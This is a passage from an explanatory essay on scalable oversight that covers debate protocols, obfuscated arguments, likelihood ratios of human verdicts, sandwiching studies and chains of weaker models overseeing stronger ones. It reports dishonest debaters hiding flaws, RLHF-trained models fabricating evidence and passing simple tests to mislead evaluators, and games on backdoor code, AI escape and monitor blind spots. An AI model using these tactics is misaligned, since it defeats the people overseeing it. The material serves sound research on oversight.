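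But Ought chose the rule after seeing the results. Under another rule, which passed a step if roughly three quarters of its judges rated it above 50%, the procedure accepted 12 true claims and 9 false ones, so acceptance raised the odds that a claim was true by a factor of only 1.4. The rule mattered this much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average rating was above 50% even for most of the false claims.

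Ought concluded that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that it was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. The experiment also didn't establish that two levels of argument worked better than one, which is an important gap because amplification needs added levels to help. The claims were probably easier than most, since Ought's staff wrote them and chose ones that suited short arguments.

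Some of the errors were ordinary mistakes by judges. In one argument, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed only that the reviewer was glad the film itself was spreading, and the judges did not notice the difference. Better instructions or simpler steps might prevent such mistakes.

Other errors came from the division of the task. One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate. Let $S$ be such a false claim, $q$ a quotation that supports it and $t$ the full review. Ought describes the pattern as

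$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad \text{but} \quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

A judge who sees only $q$ is correct to rate the claim 60% likely. The rebuttal was supposed to supply the missing context, but it was limited to 200 characters, and the evidence against the claim was spread across the review.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and gradually narrow their disagreement to a small claim, which a person judges. Unlike Ought's experts, one of the debaters may be trying to mislead the person in order to win. Debate could make local judgment much more useful, because the honest debater can direct the person to the exact step where the other side's argument fails, but only if it can find that step.

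In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate, which they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has many steps, only a few are false, and every step looks plausible.

A debater can defend a false claim, $F$, with an argument whose flaw is hard to find. The debater picks a statement, $A$, that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. The debater can split each of them in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, only one of them false. A judge who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding it. An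 honest argument of the same length would always pass this check. So even if the judge is right about all 100 statements, a pass raises the odds that the argument is honest only from even to about 1.1 to one.

Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number, and a quick test shows that it has factors other than 1 and itself. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no such factors below some number $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because a judge can learn that searching for factors is much harder than running the test. In their physics debates, they saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

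Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge who distrusts all arguments of that form may reject honest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of one honest physics argument and already had about 30 statements. The widest disagreement over any single statement at the bottom was between about 100% and 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably an unreasonable requirement. An expert may also know an answer from long experience without having a short argument that a layperson could check.

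They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it is wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument to support them, and that this problem may limit amplification as well as debate. The problem can arise in amplification without a dishonest debater, because H might split a question into subquestions that X can't answer reliably, and the resulting tree of plausible answers could look just like a tree of correct ones.

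### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a person judges the last one. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns points in proportion to the estimator's error.

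Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does this again, the next estimate is off by about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw.

The guarantees depend on how sensitive an argument is to errors in its parts. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims, $z'$ a version with some answers randomly changed, and $M$ the rule that derives the conclusion. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each separate answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$,

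$$\Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, would have to be wrong. If a random quarter of the favorable studies change, the conclusion is certain to change, so $\rho$ is 4. For a proof whose 100 steps must all hold, changing one random step is enough to change the conclusion. Each step then changes with probability 1/100, so $\rho$ is 100.

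An honest prover can win against any estimator if it has a stable argument and knows the right answer to every subclaim. In a debate with $d$ levels, its expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. For every prover strategy, honest or not, some estimator can limit the average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small error, so wrong answers don't pay on average. The limit on the computation this estimator needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per step. That is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the claims have to be split into few parts. The proof of the main theorem originally contained an error caused by the definition of stability. Three authors who joined the paper later found it, and the revision of July 2026 corrects it by considering how much the probability of each separate subclaim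 changes.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones, because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false. This is safe, but it leaves open the problem Barnes and Christiano described, which was how to recognize the honest arguments among them. In a comment on the paper, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also found the title a bit misleading.

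In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) simplify the protocol. The first AI, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The second, Bob, can either show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or pick a subclaim to debate further. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of published papers support a conclusion when in fact most don't. She must be misreporting at least a quarter of the papers she counts as favorable, so if Bob picks one of her favorable papers at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported one. If she claims that 50 out of 99 papers support it, one misreported paper could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50.

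These chances multiply over the levels of a debate. With a $\rho$ of 4 and three levels, Bob exposes a false claim at least once in 64 debates on average, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. If each split has 99 claims, checking every claim would mean checking about 970,000. But with a $\rho$ of 50, Bob's chance per debate could be as low as one in 125,000.

This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one holds on average over many questions. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can ask for verdicts but assumes nothing about how they relate to each other. The number of questions such a protocol asks must grow at least in proportion to $\rho^d$. A better-designed debate therefore can't make fragile arguments checkable with few questions unless it uses further knowledge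 about human judgment. Both protocols assume that the person's final verdict is correct.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Both sides started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and debated questions about long reading passages, while larger models replaced the human judge. Training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into debates that conveyed no useful information.

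Guan and Hou argue that the small scale isn't the only reason, because the theory shows that good strategies exist but not that this kind of training finds them. They are right, but models this small are weak evidence about what current ones would do. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), used much stronger models and got better results from ordinary debate on code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped a weaker AI judge more than a single AI adviser did, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability.

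### Tasks that keep local judgment informative

Local judgment is most useful when a conclusion can hold even if some of its parts are wrong. The total cost of a transit line, for example, might come from several hundred separate estimates. If their errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and checking a random sample gives a good idea of how reliable the total is. But the errors don't cancel if all the estimators assume the same outdated price for steel.

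Fragile arguments are also manageable if every step can be checked. One error invalidates a mathematical proof, but a computer can check each line of a formal proof and find any error. Securing a large network is much harder because one overlooked weakness may be enough for an attacker, and no person can examine everything.

In both cases, the judge's inputs have to contain the information needed for the verdict. This may be why nonfiction did better in the book experiment. Only six of the 40 test books were nonfiction, but they ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh by average rating. Wu and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence, but it makes sense if nonfiction tends to state its main points openly, while readers of a novel have to infer them from many scenes.

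Developers can sometimes make a task more suitable for judging in parts. In software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply enough tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. A transit planner could likewise ask for several passenger forecasts based on different data. But more such evidence won't help when the problem lies in how the parts fit together. Every line in a transit network can have a sensible timetable while passengers miss their connections at every interchange, and a judge can discover this only by comparing the timetables.

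## Whether people can still tell good work from bad as tasks get harder

A person who has every timetable may still be unable to tell a good transit network from a bad one. Recursive reward modeling gives people harder work to judge in each round, so it can succeed only if they can still tell good work from bad.

### How much a verdict changes the odds

Let $t$ be the true-positive rate, the share of right work that a judge approves. Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong work that the same judge approves. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of an approval:

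$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved})} = \frac{t}{f} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}.$$

The factor $t/f$ is the likelihood ratio of an approval, and $(1-t)/(1-f)$ is the ratio for a rejection. If $t$ and $f$ are equal, both ratios are 1 and neither verdict changes the odds.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can hide a judge's inability to tell good work from bad. If three quarters of the work is right, a judge who approves everything is correct 75% of the time, though those approvals don't help separate good work from bad. Accuracy across a mix of easy and hard tasks can also hide poor judgment on the hard ones. If a judge reviews 900 easy pieces of work and 100 hard ones, 90% of the verdicts counted are on easy work.

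| Work | Right work approved | Wrong work approved | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (900) | 90% | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| Hard (100) | 80% | 80% | 50% | 1 |
| All (1,000) | 89% | 17% | 86% | 5.2 |

On hard work, this judge's approval doesn't raise the odds that the work is right. A developer who saw only the bottom row would miss this and think that approval always raises the odds about fivefold. Adding more judges like this one doesn't help with hard work. If three of them make independent errors, their combined approval multiplies the odds by 729 on easy work but leaves them unchanged on hard work. A reward model trained on a million such verdicts on hard work would learn to predict very precisely what these judges approve, but it would learn nothing from them about which work is right.

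Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, found a drop of this kind when one language model judged another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions, and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, could challenge each answer before accepting or rejecting it. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 66.9% of the right first answers and 14.9% of the wrong ones without any revision, a ratio of 4.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set, it accepted 25.0% of the right ones and 32.1% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 0.8. That ratio could be below 1 by chance, but acceptance had clearly stopped favoring right answers. When GPT-5.5 answered the same questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged, the ratio was 2, so the point at which verdicts become useless depends on the models as well as the task.

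### Errors that averaging removes

Judges who are each wrong 25% of the time can make random or systematic errors. If the errors are random, each item misleads a random quarter of the judges, and a vote among many judges will almost always be right. If the errors are systematic, the same quarter of the items misleads every judge, and the vote will be wrong on all of those items, however many judges take part.

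Real judges make both kinds of error. In the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent and equally likely on every sentence, a majority vote of five raters would have been right about 90% of the time. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and the majority was right on 80.6%. Voting produced less than half the gain it would have with independent errors, because some sentences misled many raters at once. Practice improved accuracy more than voting did. In a later round, individual raters from the same pool, now more experienced, reached 82.7%.

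In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 laypeople, three to five for each question. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy from 51.5% to 61.1% on questions about long passages. On SHADE-Arena, where the task is to detect sabotage by an AI agent, accuracy fell from 43.8% to 42.2%, a difference of about one item.

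Training a reward model on thousands of human verdicts tends to cancel out occasional mistakes, much as a vote does, but the model still learns to reward the mistakes that most judges share.

### When evaluating is easier than producing

Recursive reward modeling assumes that people can often evaluate work they could not produce, because evaluating it is easier. Leike and colleagues use "easier" to mean that evaluation takes less labor, less effort or fewer insights, and they support the assumption with an analogy from computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that checking is sometimes much easier than solving.

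In the analogy, the agent looks for some $x$ that satisfies a condition $\varphi(x)$, and the user checks the condition. With a second agent, the statement becomes

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y).$$

Here $x$ is agent $A_2$'s plan, and $y$ is agent $A_1$'s response, such as an objection that helps the user judge the plan. Each further agent adds another "for every" or "there exists". In principle, this lets the user oversee problems much harder than those a person could check unaided, if $A_1$ finds the objections that matter.

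The analogy shows that some problems are easier to check than to solve, but not that transit planning is one of them. Problems belong to NP because their solutions can be checked quickly and exactly, and nobody has written down a $\varphi$ for a good transit plan. Even within NP, checking can be easy only when the answer is yes. A proposed round trip through a network is easy to check, but if someone claims that no round trip exists, there is no route to inspect.

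Human error creates a further difficulty, because the work that is hardest to produce also needs the most reliable evaluation. Suppose one proposal in a million is right, and a user approves every right proposal and one in a thousand wrong ones. Approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is right by 1,000, but that only raises them from one in a million to about one in a thousand, so nearly everything the user approves is wrong. An agent that searches until the user approves something will usually find a wrong proposal. To avoid this, the agent has to be good enough to make right proposals common, or the user has to make far fewer mistakes.

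Some flaws also don't show until after the user has judged the work. Leike and colleagues give introducing a new gene into an ecosystem as an example of a task with delayed effects. If a safe gene and a harmful one look the same for ten years, a careful user will approve both equally often in the first year. The user could wait until the difference shows, but each round of training would then take a decade.

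For yes-or-no questions, Leike and colleagues suggest asking the model to explain its answer as well. This works only if wrong answers come with worse explanations, and training for approval rewards a model for improving the explanations it gives for wrong answers.

### Models that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model for human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects people's judgments of its work. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run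 it on their own tests.

For the questions, the researchers used one reward model trained on human judgments of arguments like these and another trained on the general preferences of people comparing chatbots. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. People then evaluated 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

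| Training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Highest possible ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4, then 1.5 |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1, then 1.4 |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4, then 2.1 |

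The models' correctness barely changed. The false-positive rates cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the difference between the rates. The last column follows from the definition of the likelihood ratio, which can't exceed $1/f$ because $t$ can't exceed 1. After training, even if an evaluator approved every right answer, their approval of an argument would have less than doubled the odds that the answer was right.

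The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But that model's faulty programs were harder to read, so the students depended more on their tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet only the earlier model's program failed a student's tests. On the questions, the trained model fabricated more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Explanations of this kind are supposed to make a choice between two answers easier to judge.

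When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more correct, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The models had only seven billion parameters and are now old, and three minutes is very little time for a long passage, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The direction of the change matters more, because the same kind of evaluator's judgments became less informative once the model was trained on a signal resembling that evaluator's approval.

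### Non-experts judging work beyond them

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts use a model to answer questions that are too hard for them, and researchers score their answers against those of experts. In an encouraging early experiment in 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and offered a less hopeful explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. This strategy can outperform either the person or the model alone without anyone detecting a mistake by the model, but it stops working once the model knows everything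 the person knows.

Recchia and colleagues then asked 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each person answered four questions. The model, a version of GPT-3.5, had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking with the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its direct answers.

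The figures allow a rough estimate of how informative participants' agreement with the model was. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of them. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that they agreed with the model in about 82% of the cases where it was right and 62% of those where it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so a participant's agreement raised the odds that the model was right from three to one to about four to one. This slightly overstates the participants' skill, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways, or both. These methods would work less well with a model that lies consistently or is consistently mistaken.

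In a second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks, spending up to about 20 minutes per question researching online. They first saw GPT-4's answer and argument, and they knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports an existing belief, would produce this pattern. If the model's answer determines how people read outside evidence, access to that evidence is not enough for human judgment to serve as an anchor.

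Xu and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and a wider range of tasks. Excluding one set of questions that was too easy for the model, it was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer of unaided people. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of the items. The majority was therefore right on roughly 60% of the items the model got right, but on only about 29% of those it got wrong. Even though people had not seen the model's answers, they were least useful on the items where the chain most depended on their judgment.

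People did best relative to the model on conversations that might conceal a hidden agenda, scoring 83.3% to the model's 81.7%, a difference of one item out of 60. People noticed social manipulation, while the model noticed technical threats. But on the tasks involving deception, the model's confidence didn't indicate when it was wrong, so nobody could use that confidence to decide which conversations to send to a person.

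All of these participants were laypeople. Experts might do much better on technical questions, which would extend the range of tasks on which human verdicts are informative, but the problem would return on tasks too hard for the experts.

### What help from a model does to the anchor

In recursive reward modeling, a weak judge gets help from the previous agent, such as a critique that points out flaws in the work. As Zhang and colleagues report, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize computer code. It did better than individual people, but according to Jain and colleagues, people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

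Accuracy can therefore rise while the person contributes less and less. What the person adds depends on the likelihood ratio of their verdict, $v$, once the assistant's verdict, $m$, is known:

$$\frac{P(v \mid \text{right},\, m)}{P(v \mid \text{wrong},\, m)}.$$

Suppose half of all work is right, an assistant judges it correctly 90% of the time, and an unaided person does so 70% of the time, with independent errors. If the assistant approves a piece of work, the odds that it is right are nine to one. If the person also approves, the odds rise to 21 to one. If the person instead sees the assistant's verdict and always copies it, the person's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but the odds after both approve stay at nine to one because the person's approval adds no information.

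Disagreement between an unaided person and the assistant also helps find the assistant's errors. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the assistant gets 100 wrong. The person disagrees with 70 of those and with 270 of the correct ones, so investigating these 340 cases would find 70% of the assistant's errors. A person who copies the assistant never disagrees, so its errors pass into the next round of training with human approval.

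Studies of people who label text show how strong this pull can be. *The LLM Effect* (2024) measured how often expert annotators' labels matched a language model's. Agreement was 43.9% without the model's suggestions and 71.5% with them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators worked on subjective tasks. A model's suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels toward the model's. The researchers then scored the model against these labels. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct, was up to 0.56 higher on some labels than when they scored it against labels from unaided people. A developer who checked an assistant against verdicts it had helped people reach would make a similar mistake.

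The form of the help matters. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But it rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

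Another method divided each question into subtasks and gave people the ones on which the model had low confidence. It helped with long passages but not at all with deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model created subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

Jain and colleagues had more success when they showed raters only search results and quotations. On the sentences where their fact-checking AI was least confident, unaided raters agreed with its hidden verdict about 71% of the time when it was right and about 38% when it was wrong. With the search results and quotations, they agreed about 79% and 36% of the time. The likelihood ratio of their agreement rose from roughly 1.9 to 2.2, so their judgments became a better guide to the AI's mistakes. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised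 agreement to 86% when the AI was right, but also significantly increased agreement when it was wrong.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice can also reduce overreliance, according to research that Jain and colleagues cite. Recchia and colleagues' participants gave a first answer before they saw anything from the model, but most still deferred to it. Their first answers were only slightly better than chance, so they had little independent judgment to rely on.

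### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

A person with sound standards can still give the wrong verdict if they are mistaken about what the system did. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators watching on video praised the robot when its hand was only in front of the ball and seemed to be holding it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating such praise as feedback on the behavior the evaluator believed they saw. A developer who knew that the evaluator thought they saw a grasp could then reward grasping instead of hovering in front of the ball.

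Their method describes behavior by its features and assumes that the evaluator's score is the sum of the values of the features they believe are present. Take two features, grasping the ball and having the hand close to it, with unknown values $g$ and $n$. If the evaluator believes that both are present and gives a score of 1, then

$$g + n = 1.$$

The praise for the first video doesn't show which feature earned it. A second video clearly shows the hand close to the ball without holding it, and the evaluator gives it 0. Then $n = 0$ and $g = 1$, so hovering is worth nothing, even though the evaluator praised it in the first video. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears whenever the evaluator's beliefs across all the videos span, in the linear algebra sense, every combination of features that can occur.

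The calculation requires two kinds of knowledge that developers usually lack, one of which is what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré acknowledge that exact models of human beliefs are unrealistic, since nobody has a full list of the features people care about. They prove that a less exact model can be enough if it is flexible enough to represent everything the true one could, and they propose building it from the internal representations of a large AI model. In a training chain, interpreting human verdicts would then depend on another model, which would also need checking.

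Developers also need to know what the system really did. They can look up the position of a simulated hand, but to correct an evaluator's mistake about a mathematical proof, they must first know whether the proof is correct. The method can recover what people value from verdicts based on false beliefs, but it can't supply the missing facts about a transit plan.

### Checks that limit how often a false claim passes

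Zhang and colleagues have a person accept an AI's claim only after it passes enough checks, rather than trying to make the person's overall impression more reliable. Each check has a known limit on how often a false claim can pass.

Suppose an AI says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the dialogue starts, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for example that no speaker is in two rooms at once. The organizer then picks requirements at random and checks them against the original records. If there are 100 requirements and at least one is broken, each check has at least a 1% chance of finding a problem, no matter what the AI says.

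Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and let $r$ be the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. The highest chance that a false claim passes in practice is

$$\bar{q} = 1 - r(1 - q).$$

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar{q}$. One failed check ends the review with a rejection. If the person accepts only when the evidence reaches $1/\delta$, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most $\delta$, even if the AI adapts its answers to the questions. More persuasive arguments can't raise this limit on the false-positive rate. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment had no such limit, because the model had learned to pass the simple tests that people tend to write.

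A correct claim must also have a good chance of passing, and every extra check adds a chance of error. In the schedule example, $q$ is 0.99. If the organizer does each check correctly 90% of the time, $\bar{q}$ is 0.991, and reducing $\delta$ to 5% takes 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is at most $0.9^{332}$, which is practically zero, because the proof allows that any error may cause a rejection. Claims with many parts and a single hidden flaw are hard to certify this way, just as obfuscated arguments are hard to judge.

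The method works much better when each check is likely to catch any error. To check a product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, five such checks keep the chance of accepting a wrong product below 3.3% and the chance of accepting a right one above 91%. Redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort could let a wrong product through 6.2% of the time. These figures depend on assumptions about how often people make mistakes, and redoing the multiplication would also be reliable enough if it were half as demanding as assumed.

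No one has yet measured these rates with human reviewers. An average from an experiment wouldn't be enough, because $r$ has to hold even when an AI presents accurate records in a confusing way. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with models, Haiku accepted 6.1% of deliberately wrong answers to the science questions, and 9.1% when the model defending them also had instructions to be convincing and knew that the judge was smaller. Some other strategy might fool Haiku more often, so neither measured rate is a guaranteed limit.

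The checks also work only if the claim has a definite answer and its errors show up in a known way. A planner can list the connections that a timetable must allow and check a random sample. But there is no list of requirements that the better of designs A and B must meet and the worse must fail.

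## What a re-check needs in order to stop accumulated error

When people cannot judge most of a system's work, they can still re-check some of it between rounds against answers they established another way. Only the checked items need verified answers, so this takes less human judgment than grading everything. It also brings new outside information into the chain. But errors can keep building up even if every verified answer is right.

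### A chain with a person only at the first link

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated how a chain fares without re-checks. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They treat each link as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a stronger opponent, the Houdini, that tries to defeat the oversight. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess. With ratings $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

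$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

The whole chain fails if any Guard loses, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link, $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$. If each of ten links holds 95% of the time, the whole chain holds only about 60% of the time.

Adding links makes each game easier for the Guard but creates more chances to fail. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, the system at the end of the chain is 400 points more capable than the first Guard, and skill at the game rises point for point with general capability. A single link then succeeds 50% of the time. With two links, each Guard wins 76% of the time, and the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With three links the figures are 82% and 56%, and with four they are 85% and 52%. Two links work best here, but the chain still fails 42% of the time.

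Engels and colleagues had language models play four such games against each other and fitted ratings to the results. For a gap of 400 points in general capability and the best number of links, they estimate these chances of success:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
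| Backdoor code | Find a malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, so debate's 51.7% is hardly better than guessing for a single debate, even though it makes debate look much the safest. The same figure would be more impressive as the chance of getting two debates in a row right, since each judge would have to be right about 72% of the time. Engels and colleagues point out that, because of this baseline, the estimate for debate approaches 50% as the gap widens.

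They tested only single links and multiplied the results, and they acknowledge that real links may depend on each other in ways that make errors compound or fade. The games are simple, and people would easily spot many of the backdoors, so the percentages are weak evidence about real oversight. The multiplication matters more because it applies to any chain of independent links in which one failure is final, and re-checks are supposed to make failures repairable.

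### The case for re-checks

The argument that re-checks can stop errors from building up has five premises:

1. People have verified answers for tasks as difficult as the ones the system now does.
2. The items they check are representative of the rest of its work.
3. The check detects the errors in those items.
4. People correct what the check detects, in the rest of the work as well as in the sample.
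5. The system behaves the same way on items that nobody checks.

If all five hold well enough, the error stays below some limit, although the limit may be high.

### Why the system's own record isn't enough

Li and colleagues prove that monitors reading a system's records for signs of trouble cannot always tell whether the system has drifted from its goal. This limits their use as a substitute for verified answers, though they would take fewer resources.

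The proof compares two runs that leave identical records. In one example, a coding agent has to update a particular online service, which it reaches through an alias, a name that stands for the service's real address. The alias leads to the right service in the first run and to a different one in the second, but the agent receives the same replies in both. A monitor that reads only the record has to give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. A trusted confirmation of which service the alias leads to would settle the question. In general, extra information is enough only if, whenever two runs match in both the record and that information, the system drifted in both or in neither.

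The result applies only where such a pair of runs is possible, and someone has to establish that for each system. It also rules out only a monitor that is right about every run, so a monitor that detects unusual behavior can still be useful.

Li and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can certify in advance that a system will keep its goal forever. A system could, for example, simulate a computer program and switch to a different goal if the program ever stops. A procedure that could always determine whether such a system will switch could also determine whether any given program will stop, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. Developers can avoid this problem by restricting the kinds of system they build or by certifying behavior only for a limited time, after which they have to check again.

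### Where verified answers come from

People can establish the right answer in several ways, each with its own costs and weaknesses.

| Source | Cost | Reach | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People redo every item | As much as doing the work without AI | Tasks people can do | Fatigue and shared mistakes |
| A panel of experts | Scarce specialists' time | Questions that experts can settle | Wrong reference answers, unclear questions |
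| Waiting for the outcome | Often years | Anything with a visible result | Other causes affect the result |
| A proof checker | Translating the problem into formal language | Mathematics and some software | The formal statement differs from what people meant |

People can usually re-check only a sample, and even that can be expensive. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day, while physicists from neighboring fields would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. At those prices, a verified answer costs far more than the model's solution it is supposed to check.

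Some of the experts' answers were also wrong. Chandra and colleagues first thought that Astra had made several more mistakes. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in each case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. A person made the final decision in that study, but a training process that automatically treated the experts' answers as correct would have taught the model to repeat those errors.

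A larger audit found the same problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions from six widely used physics tests. For three tests based on public exercises, they examined 152 cases where the graders had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was wrong in only four of them, and in the other 148 the question, the reference answer or the grading was at fault. These tests differ from a careful re-check because their makers had to produce many questions cheaply, but their reference answers were supposed to be verified.

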